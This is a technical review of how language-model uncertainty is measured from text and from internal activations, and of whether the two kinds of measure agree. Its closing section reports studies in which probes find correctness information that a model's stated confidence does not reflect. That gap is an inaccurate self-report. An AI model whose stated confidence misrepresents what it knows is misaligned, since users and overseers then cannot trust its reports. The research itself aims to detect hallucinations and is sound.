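# Black-box and white-box measures of model uncertainty, and whether they converge

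## What model uncertainty is and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software chooses one, usually partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. Model uncertainty is roughly how widely the possible answers vary. Researchers measure it mainly to catch errors. Language models write false statements (often called hallucinations) as fluently as true ones, and a system could use a score that distinguished them to decide when to withhold an answer, look something up or pass the question to a person.

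Black-box measures compute such a score using only the text a model produces, for example by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking the same question ten times and comparing the replies. White-box measures use numbers from inside the model, either its token probabilities or its activations, which are the intermediate values its layers compute. A user of a commercial chatbot often has only the text, while someone running an open-weight model has access to all three. If the two kinds of measure converge, users of closed models lose little by relying on text, and each kind might serve as a check on the other. Whether they converge depends a good deal on the definitions of "uncertainty", "black-box" and "converge", and researchers use all three words in more than one way.

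### Uncertainty and confidence

Language generation has no universally accepted formal definition of uncertainty, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out, and some authors use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. The most useful distinction comes from Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*. Uncertainty belongs to a question. It describes the model's whole spread of answers, and the standard formula for it is the entropy

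U(x) = −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x),

where x is the question and the sum runs over every possible answer s. The value is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Confidence belongs to a question and one particular answer to it. The simplest version is C(x, s) = p(s | x), the probability of that answer.

An example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between uncertainty and confidence. The question is "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The right answer is G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, but a language model may write G12C on one try and G12D on the next. Suppose it writes G12C seven times in ten and G12D the other three. The question then has a single uncertainty, while the two answers have different confidences,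 about 0.7 and 0.3. Many studies use the question's uncertainty to predict whether a particular answer is right. Lin and colleagues object to this, and the example shows why. A user who receives G12D needs to know that answer's confidence, 0.3, but the question's uncertainty is the same whichever answer the model gives.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can be certain of an answer without knowing the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge and certainty as separate axes. Simhi and colleagues ask a model a question directly and repeatedly, and count it as knowing the answer if it is consistently right and as lacking the knowledge if it is consistently wrong. They then look for other prompts under which a model that knows the answer still gets it wrong. Wrong answers fall into four kinds, depending on whether the model knows the right answer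 and whether it is certain of the wrong one. A model that has learned a common misconception, for example, will repeat it every time, with low uncertainty and no knowledge. Because the knowledge test relies on repeated answers, it overlaps with some measures of uncertainty. They therefore check it by steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. They reason that steering can restore a right answer only if the model already has it.

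Uncertainty can also come from the question. Statisticians call this part aleatoric, and call the part that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. When, asked Lin and colleagues in 2023, did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl? Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, find the two-way split too coarse for language and use three sources:

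- missing knowledge, where the question has one right answer and the model may not have it;
- output variability, where many answers are right ("Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert");
- input ambiguity, where nobody could answer without knowing what the user meant.

Each cause of uncertainty calls for a different response. If the system lacks the knowledge to answer, it should abstain or look the answer up. If the question has many right answers, it should give one of them, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means.

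The source of uncertainty matters for convergence because the measures react to it differently. A model with ten good desert animals to choose from will name different ones on different tries and give each a modest probability. If asked whether "camel" is a correct answer, the same model should be nearly certain that it is. Two measures could therefore disagree without either being faulty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the related point that scores which mix ambiguity with ignorance predict errors less reliably. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that varied answers can mislead even as a sign of ambiguity, because they also reflect gaps in what the model knows. It proposes counting the plausible readings of a question without generating any answers. Short factual questions with a single right answer, such as the sotorasib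 question, avoid most of this problem.

### One question, seven measures

Take a model that has answered "KRAS G12C" and apply each measure in turn. The figures are illustrative.

Stated confidence is the confidence rating a model gives when prompted. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 10, divided by ten. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses a whole number from 0 to 100 in one format and five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", in another. Measuring stated confidence takes one reply and requires access only to the model's text output.

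Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from whether it chooses to answer. In another format from Ghosh and colleagues, the model may answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. A model that tries to maximize its average score will therefore answer when its confidence exceeds two-thirds and pass when it is lower, but a given model may not be trying to do this. The measure needs only text, but it shows only whether confidence is above the threshold, which is less precise than a stated confidence number.

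To measure sampling agreement, one asks a model the same question repeatedly and calculates the share of replies that give the same answer. If seven out of ten replies name G12C, the agreement is 0.7. Replies have to be matched by meaning, because "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" are different strings that mean the same thing. A second language model, often a smaller one, usually does this matching. The measure is still black-box because the second model uses only the first model's text.

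Token probability comes straight from the model's output layer. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.62. The probability of the whole string is their product, 0.40. The last token's probability is low because G12D competes with G12C, and this is the doubt that matters. The first token's probability is low only because the answer might have started with "The". Raw token probability therefore mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. It also shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers average the log probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them up, which turns 0.40 into 0.83 here. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Multiple-choice questions are simpler because researchers can read off the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to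 one.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the wording from the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question (they use ten).
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy of the groups.

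Suppose the sampled strings are "KRAS G12C" (probability 0.40), "The G12C mutant of KRAS" (0.15) and "KRAS G12D" (0.24). The first two share a meaning, so without any correction for length, the group totals are 0.55 and 0.24. These rescale to 0.70 and 0.30, which gives an entropy of 0.61. A discrete variant uses the share of replies in each group instead of probabilities, and it approaches the full estimate as the number of samples grows. With ten replies split seven to three, it also gives 0.61. It would give zero if all ten replies had the same meaning and about 2.3 if each had a different one. Errors in grouping can distort the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the judge separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", which made a consistent model look uncertain. The term "semantic entropy" is also used for more than one formula. Zhang and colleagues average the negative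 logarithms of the group totals with equal weight, which would give 1.01 for the same three strings.

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues ran, the prompt also lists the other sampled answers and begins with up to twenty worked examples with known outcomes. Like stated confidence, P(True) involves asking the model about its own answer, but the result is read from the token probabilities instead of the text. Without access to those probabilities, one could only estimate P(True) by asking many times and counting how often the model writes "True".

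A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Researchers record the activations for a few hundred or thousand questions, label each question, train the classifier, and apply it to new questions. This requires labels and access to the model's internals. Studies differ in what they train the probe to predict. Farquhar and colleagues train theirs to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Ghosh and colleagues take the activations at the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer, and train the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers will vary more than usual in meaning. If this kind of probe agrees with sampling, that is partly because it was trained to predict sampling results. A probe can also predict well by using the topic or phrasing of a question, so Ghosh and colleagues compare theirs with a classifier that uses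 only the question's words. For a related measure called P(IK), short for "I know", Kadavath and colleagues train an extra output on the model to estimate whether it will answer a question correctly, without being given a proposed answer.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers disagree about whether semantic entropy is a black-box or a white-box measure. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) count it as behavioural, alongside other comparisons of sampled answers. Agnimo and colleagues (2026) count it as white-box, because the full version needs token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it as their proxy for internal confidence, which they compare with stated confidence. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classes it as black-box, and Goloburda and colleagues (2026) call it a hybrid. A survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large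 Language Models*, puts it in a third category, grey-box, for models that reveal their token probabilities and little else. Researchers also disagree about P(True), which is black-box in that survey but white-box for Chauhan, for Agnimo and colleagues, and for Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*.

Some of these authors classify a measure by the access it requires, others by the kind of evidence it draws on, and Zhang and colleagues by its role in their comparison. Each choice is defensible, but whether the measures are judged to converge can depend on it. If stated confidence and semantic entropy ranked questions quite differently, Zhang and colleagues' classification would make this a disagreement between the model's stated confidence and its internal state. Under Ghosh and colleagues' classification, it would be a disagreement between two kinds of outward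 behaviour, which would imply nothing about the internal state. If semantic entropy closely tracked token probability, Chauhan would count this as agreement between a black-box and a white-box measure, while Agnimo and colleagues would count it as a resemblance between two white-box measures.

In the rest of this report, a measure is black-box if it needs only the model's text, and white-box if it needs token probabilities, activations or weights.

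| Measure | What it needs | What it scores | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of one reply | An answer | Black-box |
| Choice to abstain | Text of one reply | A question | Black-box |
| Sampling agreement | Text of several replies | An answer | Black-box |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text of several replies | A question | Black-box |
| Semantic entropy, full | Several replies and their token probabilities | A question | White-box |
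| Token probability | Token probabilities of one reply | An answer | White-box |
| P(True) | Token probabilities of a follow-up reply | An answer | White-box |
| Hidden-state probe | Activations and labelled examples | A question or an answer | White-box |

Under this rule, the two versions of semantic entropy fall into different classes although they estimate the same quantity. "White-box" also covers a wide range of measures. Some closed models provide token probabilities through their programming interfaces, so Chauhan could compute white-box scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without access to their activations. Readers can therefore tell little about what a study compared from the class alone, and the specific measure needs to be named every time.

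### Three senses of convergence

Two measures converge when they agree with each other, whether or not either is accurate. Agreement can mean at least three things, and two measures can agree in one sense but not another. For example, if a model states confidences of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90 on four questions, and its sampling agreement is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the two measures rank the questions in the same order but their values differ by as much as 0.6.

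The two measures rank the questions identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. This statistic, which researchers usually use to measure this kind of convergence, compares the two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).

The numerical values, however, are far apart, by 0.6 on the last question. Zhang and colleagues call closeness in value "magnitude agreement" and measure it as the distance between the two scores after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy is not a probability and has no natural 0-to-1 scale, so they report only correlation for free-form answers. Close values do not guarantee a shared ranking either. If both measures' scores cluster between 0.90 and 0.95, a condition known as saturation, the distance between them will be tiny even when their rankings are unrelated.

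Two measures can also converge in their verdicts on which answers to trust, which a deployed system acts on. With a threshold of 0.5 for both measures, all four answers pass on stated confidence and two pass on sampling agreement. Raising the threshold for stated confidence to 0.92 makes the verdicts match. Convergence in this sense therefore depends on who sets the thresholds and how. Chauhan chooses each measure's threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible on the test questions, then reports the share of wrong answers on which two measures give different verdicts. This procedure is sensible, but it requires an answer key. A user without one might set different thresholds and see more or less disagreement.

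### Scoring a measure against the truth

Comparing a measure with whether answers are correct requires different statistics, which assess different properties. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual statistic for it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all doesn't change it. The prediction–rejection ratio, which Goloburda and colleagues prefer, has a similar purpose. It tracks how the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect order.

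Calibration is the match between confidence and the observed rate of success. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A lower ECE means better calibration. ECE figures from different studies are not always comparable because the result depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Ghosh and colleagues report results for both ten and fifteen bins of equal width.

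The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better here too. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers that received the same confidence, so lower values are better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged over the same groups, and higher values are better. The last term depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of answers that are right.

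An example shows why the split matters. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One forecaster gives each answer a 60% chance of being right. Another gives fifty of the answers a 95% chance, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other fifty a 35% chance, and 15 of those are right.

| | Always says 60% | Says 95% or 35% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability (error) | 0 | 0.0025 |
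| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no reason to trust one answer over another. The other forecaster is more useful despite being slightly overconfident throughout and having a worse ECE. Ranking the two by ECE alone would therefore put the less useful one first. Ghosh and colleagues raise this concern about stated confidence, which can have a low calibration error because it stays near the average.

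The second forecaster's fault is easier to repair. Someone with a record of past results could change the 95% to 90% and the 35% to 30%, which would remove the calibration error without changing the ranking. Relabelling can't produce a ranking for the first forecaster, because every answer has the same number.

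## Why sampled answers and token probabilities should agree

The best reason to expect sampled answers and token probabilities to agree is that they come from the same distribution. The software draws each token according to its probability, so the chance of drawing a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, called the sequence probability. If that product is 0.6, about 60% of a large number of samples will be that answer. Counting samples, which requires only the text, should therefore give about the same number as multiplying the token probabilities. This argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned or whether its answers are correct.

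### How many samples it takes

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each with a single wording, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A researcher who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by sampling n answers and counting how often each appears. The share that match the most likely answer will be 0.6 on average, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 0.155 for 10 samples and 0.049 for 100. Most studies use about ten samples, and with ten, roughly one run in three in this example would give a share of 0.4 or less, or 0.8 or more.

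Entropy computed from counts is also too low on average. The least likely answer has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and an answer that never appears adds nothing to the entropy. The estimate averages 0.78 nats with ten samples and 0.89 with 100. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found this underestimation in five open-weight models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. It was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have many right answers. The paper reduced it with a method from ecology, which uses the number of species a survey recorded only once to estimate how many it missed. *SENECA* (2026) offers another correction. The error matters for convergence because it grows with the number of possible answers. Ten samples can't give an entropy above ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so very uncertain questions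 look more alike than they are.

### What breaks the match

More samples reduce these errors but not other mismatches, which arise because researchers often compare sampling agreement with something other than the answer's probability.

The two measures most often disagree because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose an answer has probability 0.6, split between two wordings with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. Sampling agreement matches replies by meaning, so it still approaches 0.6, but no single reply has a sequence probability above 0.35. If an answer has enough possible wordings, a model can give it every time and still assign a low sequence probability to each reply. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows the effect on entropy with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94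 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. Adding the probabilities of all the wordings would make the measures agree, but nobody can list every wording. The total for the distinct wordings sampled so far is only a lower bound on the probability of the meaning (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*).

Length has a similar effect. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of only 0.36, although the model strongly favoured every token. The usual remedy is to average per token, which gives 0.95 here but can make the score too high in other cases. If nineteen of the twenty tokens are certain and the one that carries the fact has probability 0.5, the sequence probability is 0.5, which matches how often the model will write the sentence, but the per-token average is 0.97. After averaging, the score is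 no longer the probability that the model produces the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes about its own method.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret averaging as an assumption that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which is true of some tasks and false of others. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that averaging made sequence probability worse at detecting wrong solutions. Length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong solutions there, and averaging removed that signal. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also warns that averaging can introduce a new bias.

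Sampling settings change the distribution that answers are drawn from. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the three answers in the first example are single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. A common form, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would drop the third answer and rescale the others to 0.67 and 0.33. Token probabilities recorded before these changes therefore describe a different distribution from the one the samples follow.

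Even the standard experiments have this mismatch. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but they also used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They judged whether the model was right from a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. They report that their method isn't particularly sensitive to such details, whereas Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature and sampling method could matter a good deal. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids the problem, as does applying the same changes to the recorded probabilities.

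Reasoning before the answer causes a larger gap. Many models write out a chain of reasoning first, and different runs can produce different chains. The probability of answer a to question q is then

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) P(a | q, r),

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning trace r. A single run reveals only P(a | q, r) for the trace that the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of traces lead to an answer A and give it a probability of 0.98, while the rest lead elsewhere and give A only 0.03. The true probability of A is 0.60, and about six in ten sampled answers will be A. In a run that ends in A, however, the token probability of the answer will usually be 0.98, because by then the reasoning has settled the matter. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, scores answers to reasoning questions over the question, one trace and the answer joined together. This measures how well the answer fits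 that trace. Averaging over many traces would recover P(a | q), but it requires repeated sampling, and when each trace gives an answer a probability near 0 or 1, the average is almost the same as a count.

### Semantic entropy from counts and from likelihoods

Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem, and its black-box version (based on counts) can be compared directly with its white-box version (weighted by probabilities). In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues tested both on Llama 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across thirty combinations of model and task, the white-box version predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, and the black-box version performed similarly. Entropy over ungrouped strings, which uses the same token probabilities, reached 0.691. For these models, grouping answers by meaning mattered far more than access to the probabilities.

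McCabe and colleagues also found that the two versions track each other closely, and that the white-box version underestimates entropy in the same way. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because both versions use the same replies and the same groups. The token probabilities are used only as weights, and averaging per token makes the weights nearly equal. For example, if G12C and G12D in the sotorasib question each have one wording of five tokens, with sequence probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their per-token averages are 0.93 and 0.79. If seven replies name G12C and three name G12D, weighting each reply by its average gives the groups shares of 0.73 and 0.27, with an entropy of 0.58. Counting the replies gives shares of 0.70 and 0.30, with an entropy of 0.61.

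Farquhar and colleagues state that the count-based version converges to the weighted one as the number of samples grows. In this example it would not, because the weighted version would stay near 0.58 no matter how many replies were sampled. The two versions have the same limit if the weights are whole-sequence probabilities and each distinct string is counted once.

Ciosek and colleagues compared the versions on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B, using four sets of questions. With five replies per question, the AUROC of the per-token version was within 0.012 of the count-based one in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Whole-sequence probabilities changed the AUROC more, and lowered it in ten of the twelve. With only two replies, whole-sequence probabilities gave a higher AUROC than counts in every combination, by up to 0.05, although many of the gains were within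 the margin of error. Two replies either match or don't, so the count-based measure can take only two values, and the probabilities add some detail.

Ciosek and colleagues propose an estimator that starts from the counts and treats the sequence probabilities as lower bounds on the probability of each meaning. It needed 59% as many samples as the earlier versions to reach the same AUROC. It can work with a single reply, because a reply with a probability near 1 leaves almost no probability for any other answer. Combining counts and probabilities helps most when there are few samples, which is also when the two differ most.

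### Predicting the spread from activations

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore tried to predict the result of sampling from the model's activations in a single pass. A semantic entropy probe is a hidden-state probe that they trained as follows:

1. Generate one answer to a question, always choosing the likeliest token, and record the activations at a given layer and token.
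2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the count-based semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the threshold that best divides the entropies into two groups.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations.

None of these steps requires known correct answers. On short answers from Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. In this test, the AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a high-entropy question above a low-entropy one, so it measures how well the probe agrees with sampling, not whether the model's answers are correct. Probes that read activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did almost as well.

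Some link between activations and samples is inevitable, since the model computes its token probabilities from its activations. But those probabilities cover only the next token. The probe's result at the end of the question is more informative, because it predicts how much whole answers will vary in meaning.

A probe might instead recognise types of question that tend to produce varied answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect this happened on BioASQ, where the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very high even in early layers. BioASQ includes many yes–no questions, whose answers can't vary much. To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Although the probe had been trained without passages, its estimated chance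 of high entropy also fell, from typically around 0.9 without the passage. Since the questions were the same, their topics can't explain the drop. The probe could still have been reacting to the presence of any passage, which a control with irrelevant passages would have tested.

Semantic entropy probes also predict wrong answers, but less well than sampling does. On familiar types of question, they did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On sets of questions left out of training, their AUROCs were 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it.

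### The consistency hypothesis

Sampling agreement could match the model's probabilities perfectly and still be useless for catching errors, if the model's favourite answers were no more likely to be right than the others. Methods that use agreement to catch errors need a further assumption, which Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call the consistency hypothesis. They turn it into three statements about answers to the same question:

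- Sim-Correct: right answers resemble other right answers more than wrong answers resemble right ones.
- Sim-Separate: right answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other.
- Sim-Any: right answers resemble the other answers, whether right or wrong, more than wrong answers do.

Only Sim-Any is of direct use in practice, because the others require knowing which answers are right.

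Xiao and colleagues sampled thirty answers per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They scored the similarity of each pair by word overlap and grouped the scores into one set for right answers and another for wrong ones. They then used a one-sided t-test to check whether the average was higher in the set for right answers. They ran the test on eight datasets: three for question answering (mainly with Granite 13B), two for summarization (Llama 3 8B) and three for translating questions into SQL, a database query language (Code Llama 34B).

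The average similarity was higher for right answers in all eight datasets, under all three statements. Sim-Correct showed the largest difference. Support was weakest in summarization, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. In two of the three SQL datasets, support was also weaker for a DeepSeek 33B model that Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned on SQL questions than for Code Llama. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which would weaken any measure that relies on wrong answers differing from one another.

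The pattern is less dependable for individual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the researchers had to pool about five questions before Sim-Any passed the test in 60% of the groups. Even this result may overstate the pattern's reliability, because the pairs of answers are not independent. Thirty answers produce 435 pairs, but each answer appears in 29 of them, so the t-test overstates the strength of the evidence. For question answering and summarization, the researchers also judged correctness by overlap with a reference text. Answers that share words with the same reference tend to share words with each other, which favours the hypothesis. The hypothesis also held for SQL, where this problem does not arise because a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

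Xiao and colleagues then used an answer's average similarity to the other samples as a confidence score. Their best black-box version had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on Spider, one of the SQL datasets. The average log probability of the tokens, a white-box score, did worse, at 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. The white-box score averaged over the tokens of a single answer, so it had the problems with wording and length described above, and its lower AUROC doesn't mean that the probabilities contained less information than the samples.

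### What the argument does not cover

The sampling argument applies to the distribution of a model's answers, not to the confidence it states. When a model writes "90%" after an answer, that number is more text, with token probabilities of its own. If the model writes "90%" every time, samples and token probabilities will agree that it does so, but nine in ten of its answers need not match. Only training could link the stated number to the share of matching answers. In 30 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option on individual classification questions.

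The argument also leaves out activations that never affect the output. If a middle layer contains a signal that an answer is wrong, but the later layers don't use it, the signal changes neither the token probabilities nor the distribution of samples. A hidden-state probe might find the signal, but no number of sampled answers would reveal it.

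## The case that models know more than they say

Several research groups hold that a model's activations contain good information about whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence does not reflect it. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden factual knowledge if some function of its internals ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its outputs does. In three models, the internal score measured more knowledge than every external score, with an average relative gap of 40%.

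The usual evidence compares a model's own statements with the predictions of a probe trained on its hidden states to tell whether its answers are correct. If this view is right, black-box and white-box measures diverge because the model's statements poorly reflect the information in its hidden states, and users who see only text miss information that better reporting could provide.

### An early comparison

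Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compared five kinds of confidence estimate on eight open-weight models: Falcon 7B and 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral (46.7B), each with and without instruction tuning. They tested whether the estimates could separate true statements from false ones, which they made by swapping a detail in a Wikipedia fact ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). They also tested whether the estimates could predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. One of the five was a probe, a small neural network that read the activations at layer 24.

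The probe was the most reliable estimator on both tasks. Mahaut and colleagues scored the estimators by the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking statistic whose chance level is the share of positive cases. On the statements, the probe beat average token probability by about 0.3, and only the stated confidence of Mistral 7B Instruct came close to the probe. On the questions, nearly all the other estimates were close to or below chance, except those for Falcon 40B Instruct. Probes trained on the Wikipedia statements still worked on statements from another dataset, although their scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31.

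Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the probe. The probe for statements was trained on about 54,000 labelled examples, while the other methods used none. The token-probability score was also weak by design on the question task. There was no answer to score yet, so it measured how likely the model found the words of the question. Mahaut and colleagues expected stated confidence to close some of the gap as models got better at following instructions, but doubted that prompting could ever extract all the information in the activations.

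### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why the confidence a model states can be inaccurate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on four datasets: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They wrote three prompts. The first asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence. The second asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The third, a joint prompt, asks for both.

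They built the accuracy probe in three steps:

1. Give the model a question with the solve-only prompt and record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
2. Sample 50 answers and compute the share that are right, which they call empirical accuracy.
3. Fit a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) to predict this share from the activations.

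In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, this probe's output at layer 21 correlated with empirical accuracy at r = 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's rating under the rate-only prompt even better than the first predicted accuracy. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, the cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will output. They call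 the resulting miscalibration a failure of readout, because the model has the information but doesn't use it when generating that confidence.

Miao and Ungar also built a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, and built an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two rose to +0.26 under the rate-only prompt, but was negative throughout under the joint prompt and reached −0.63. They call this shift the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem distorts the confidence rating. They propose that the model treats activations that reflect effort as signs of engagement, when they indicate difficulty.

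The experiment doesn't support that explanation well. The joint prompt, printed in an appendix, instructs the model to state its confidence first and then solve the problem. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, so reasoning can't have changed the directions. The change of instructions evidently did, perhaps because the model was preparing for a different task. The two cosines also come from different layers (21 and 15), so they don't measure a change at any one layer.

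White-box measures were not generally better in this study either. On MATH, the token probability of the chosen answer had a calibration error of 0.68 to 0.75 across the three models, while stated confidence had an error of 0.15 to 0.36. Token probability likely did worse because the solution a model has just written makes its final answer look almost certain. The case for hidden information therefore depends on the trained probes.

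### Forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested the view on models that predict real events. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting. It takes in news excerpts, reasons, and gives a short answer with a probability. The prompt states that a Brier score will determine the model's reward, which amounts to asking for honest probabilities. The probe uses the activations at layer 21 over the prompt and the reasoning. They ran the same comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they did not retrain.

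| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

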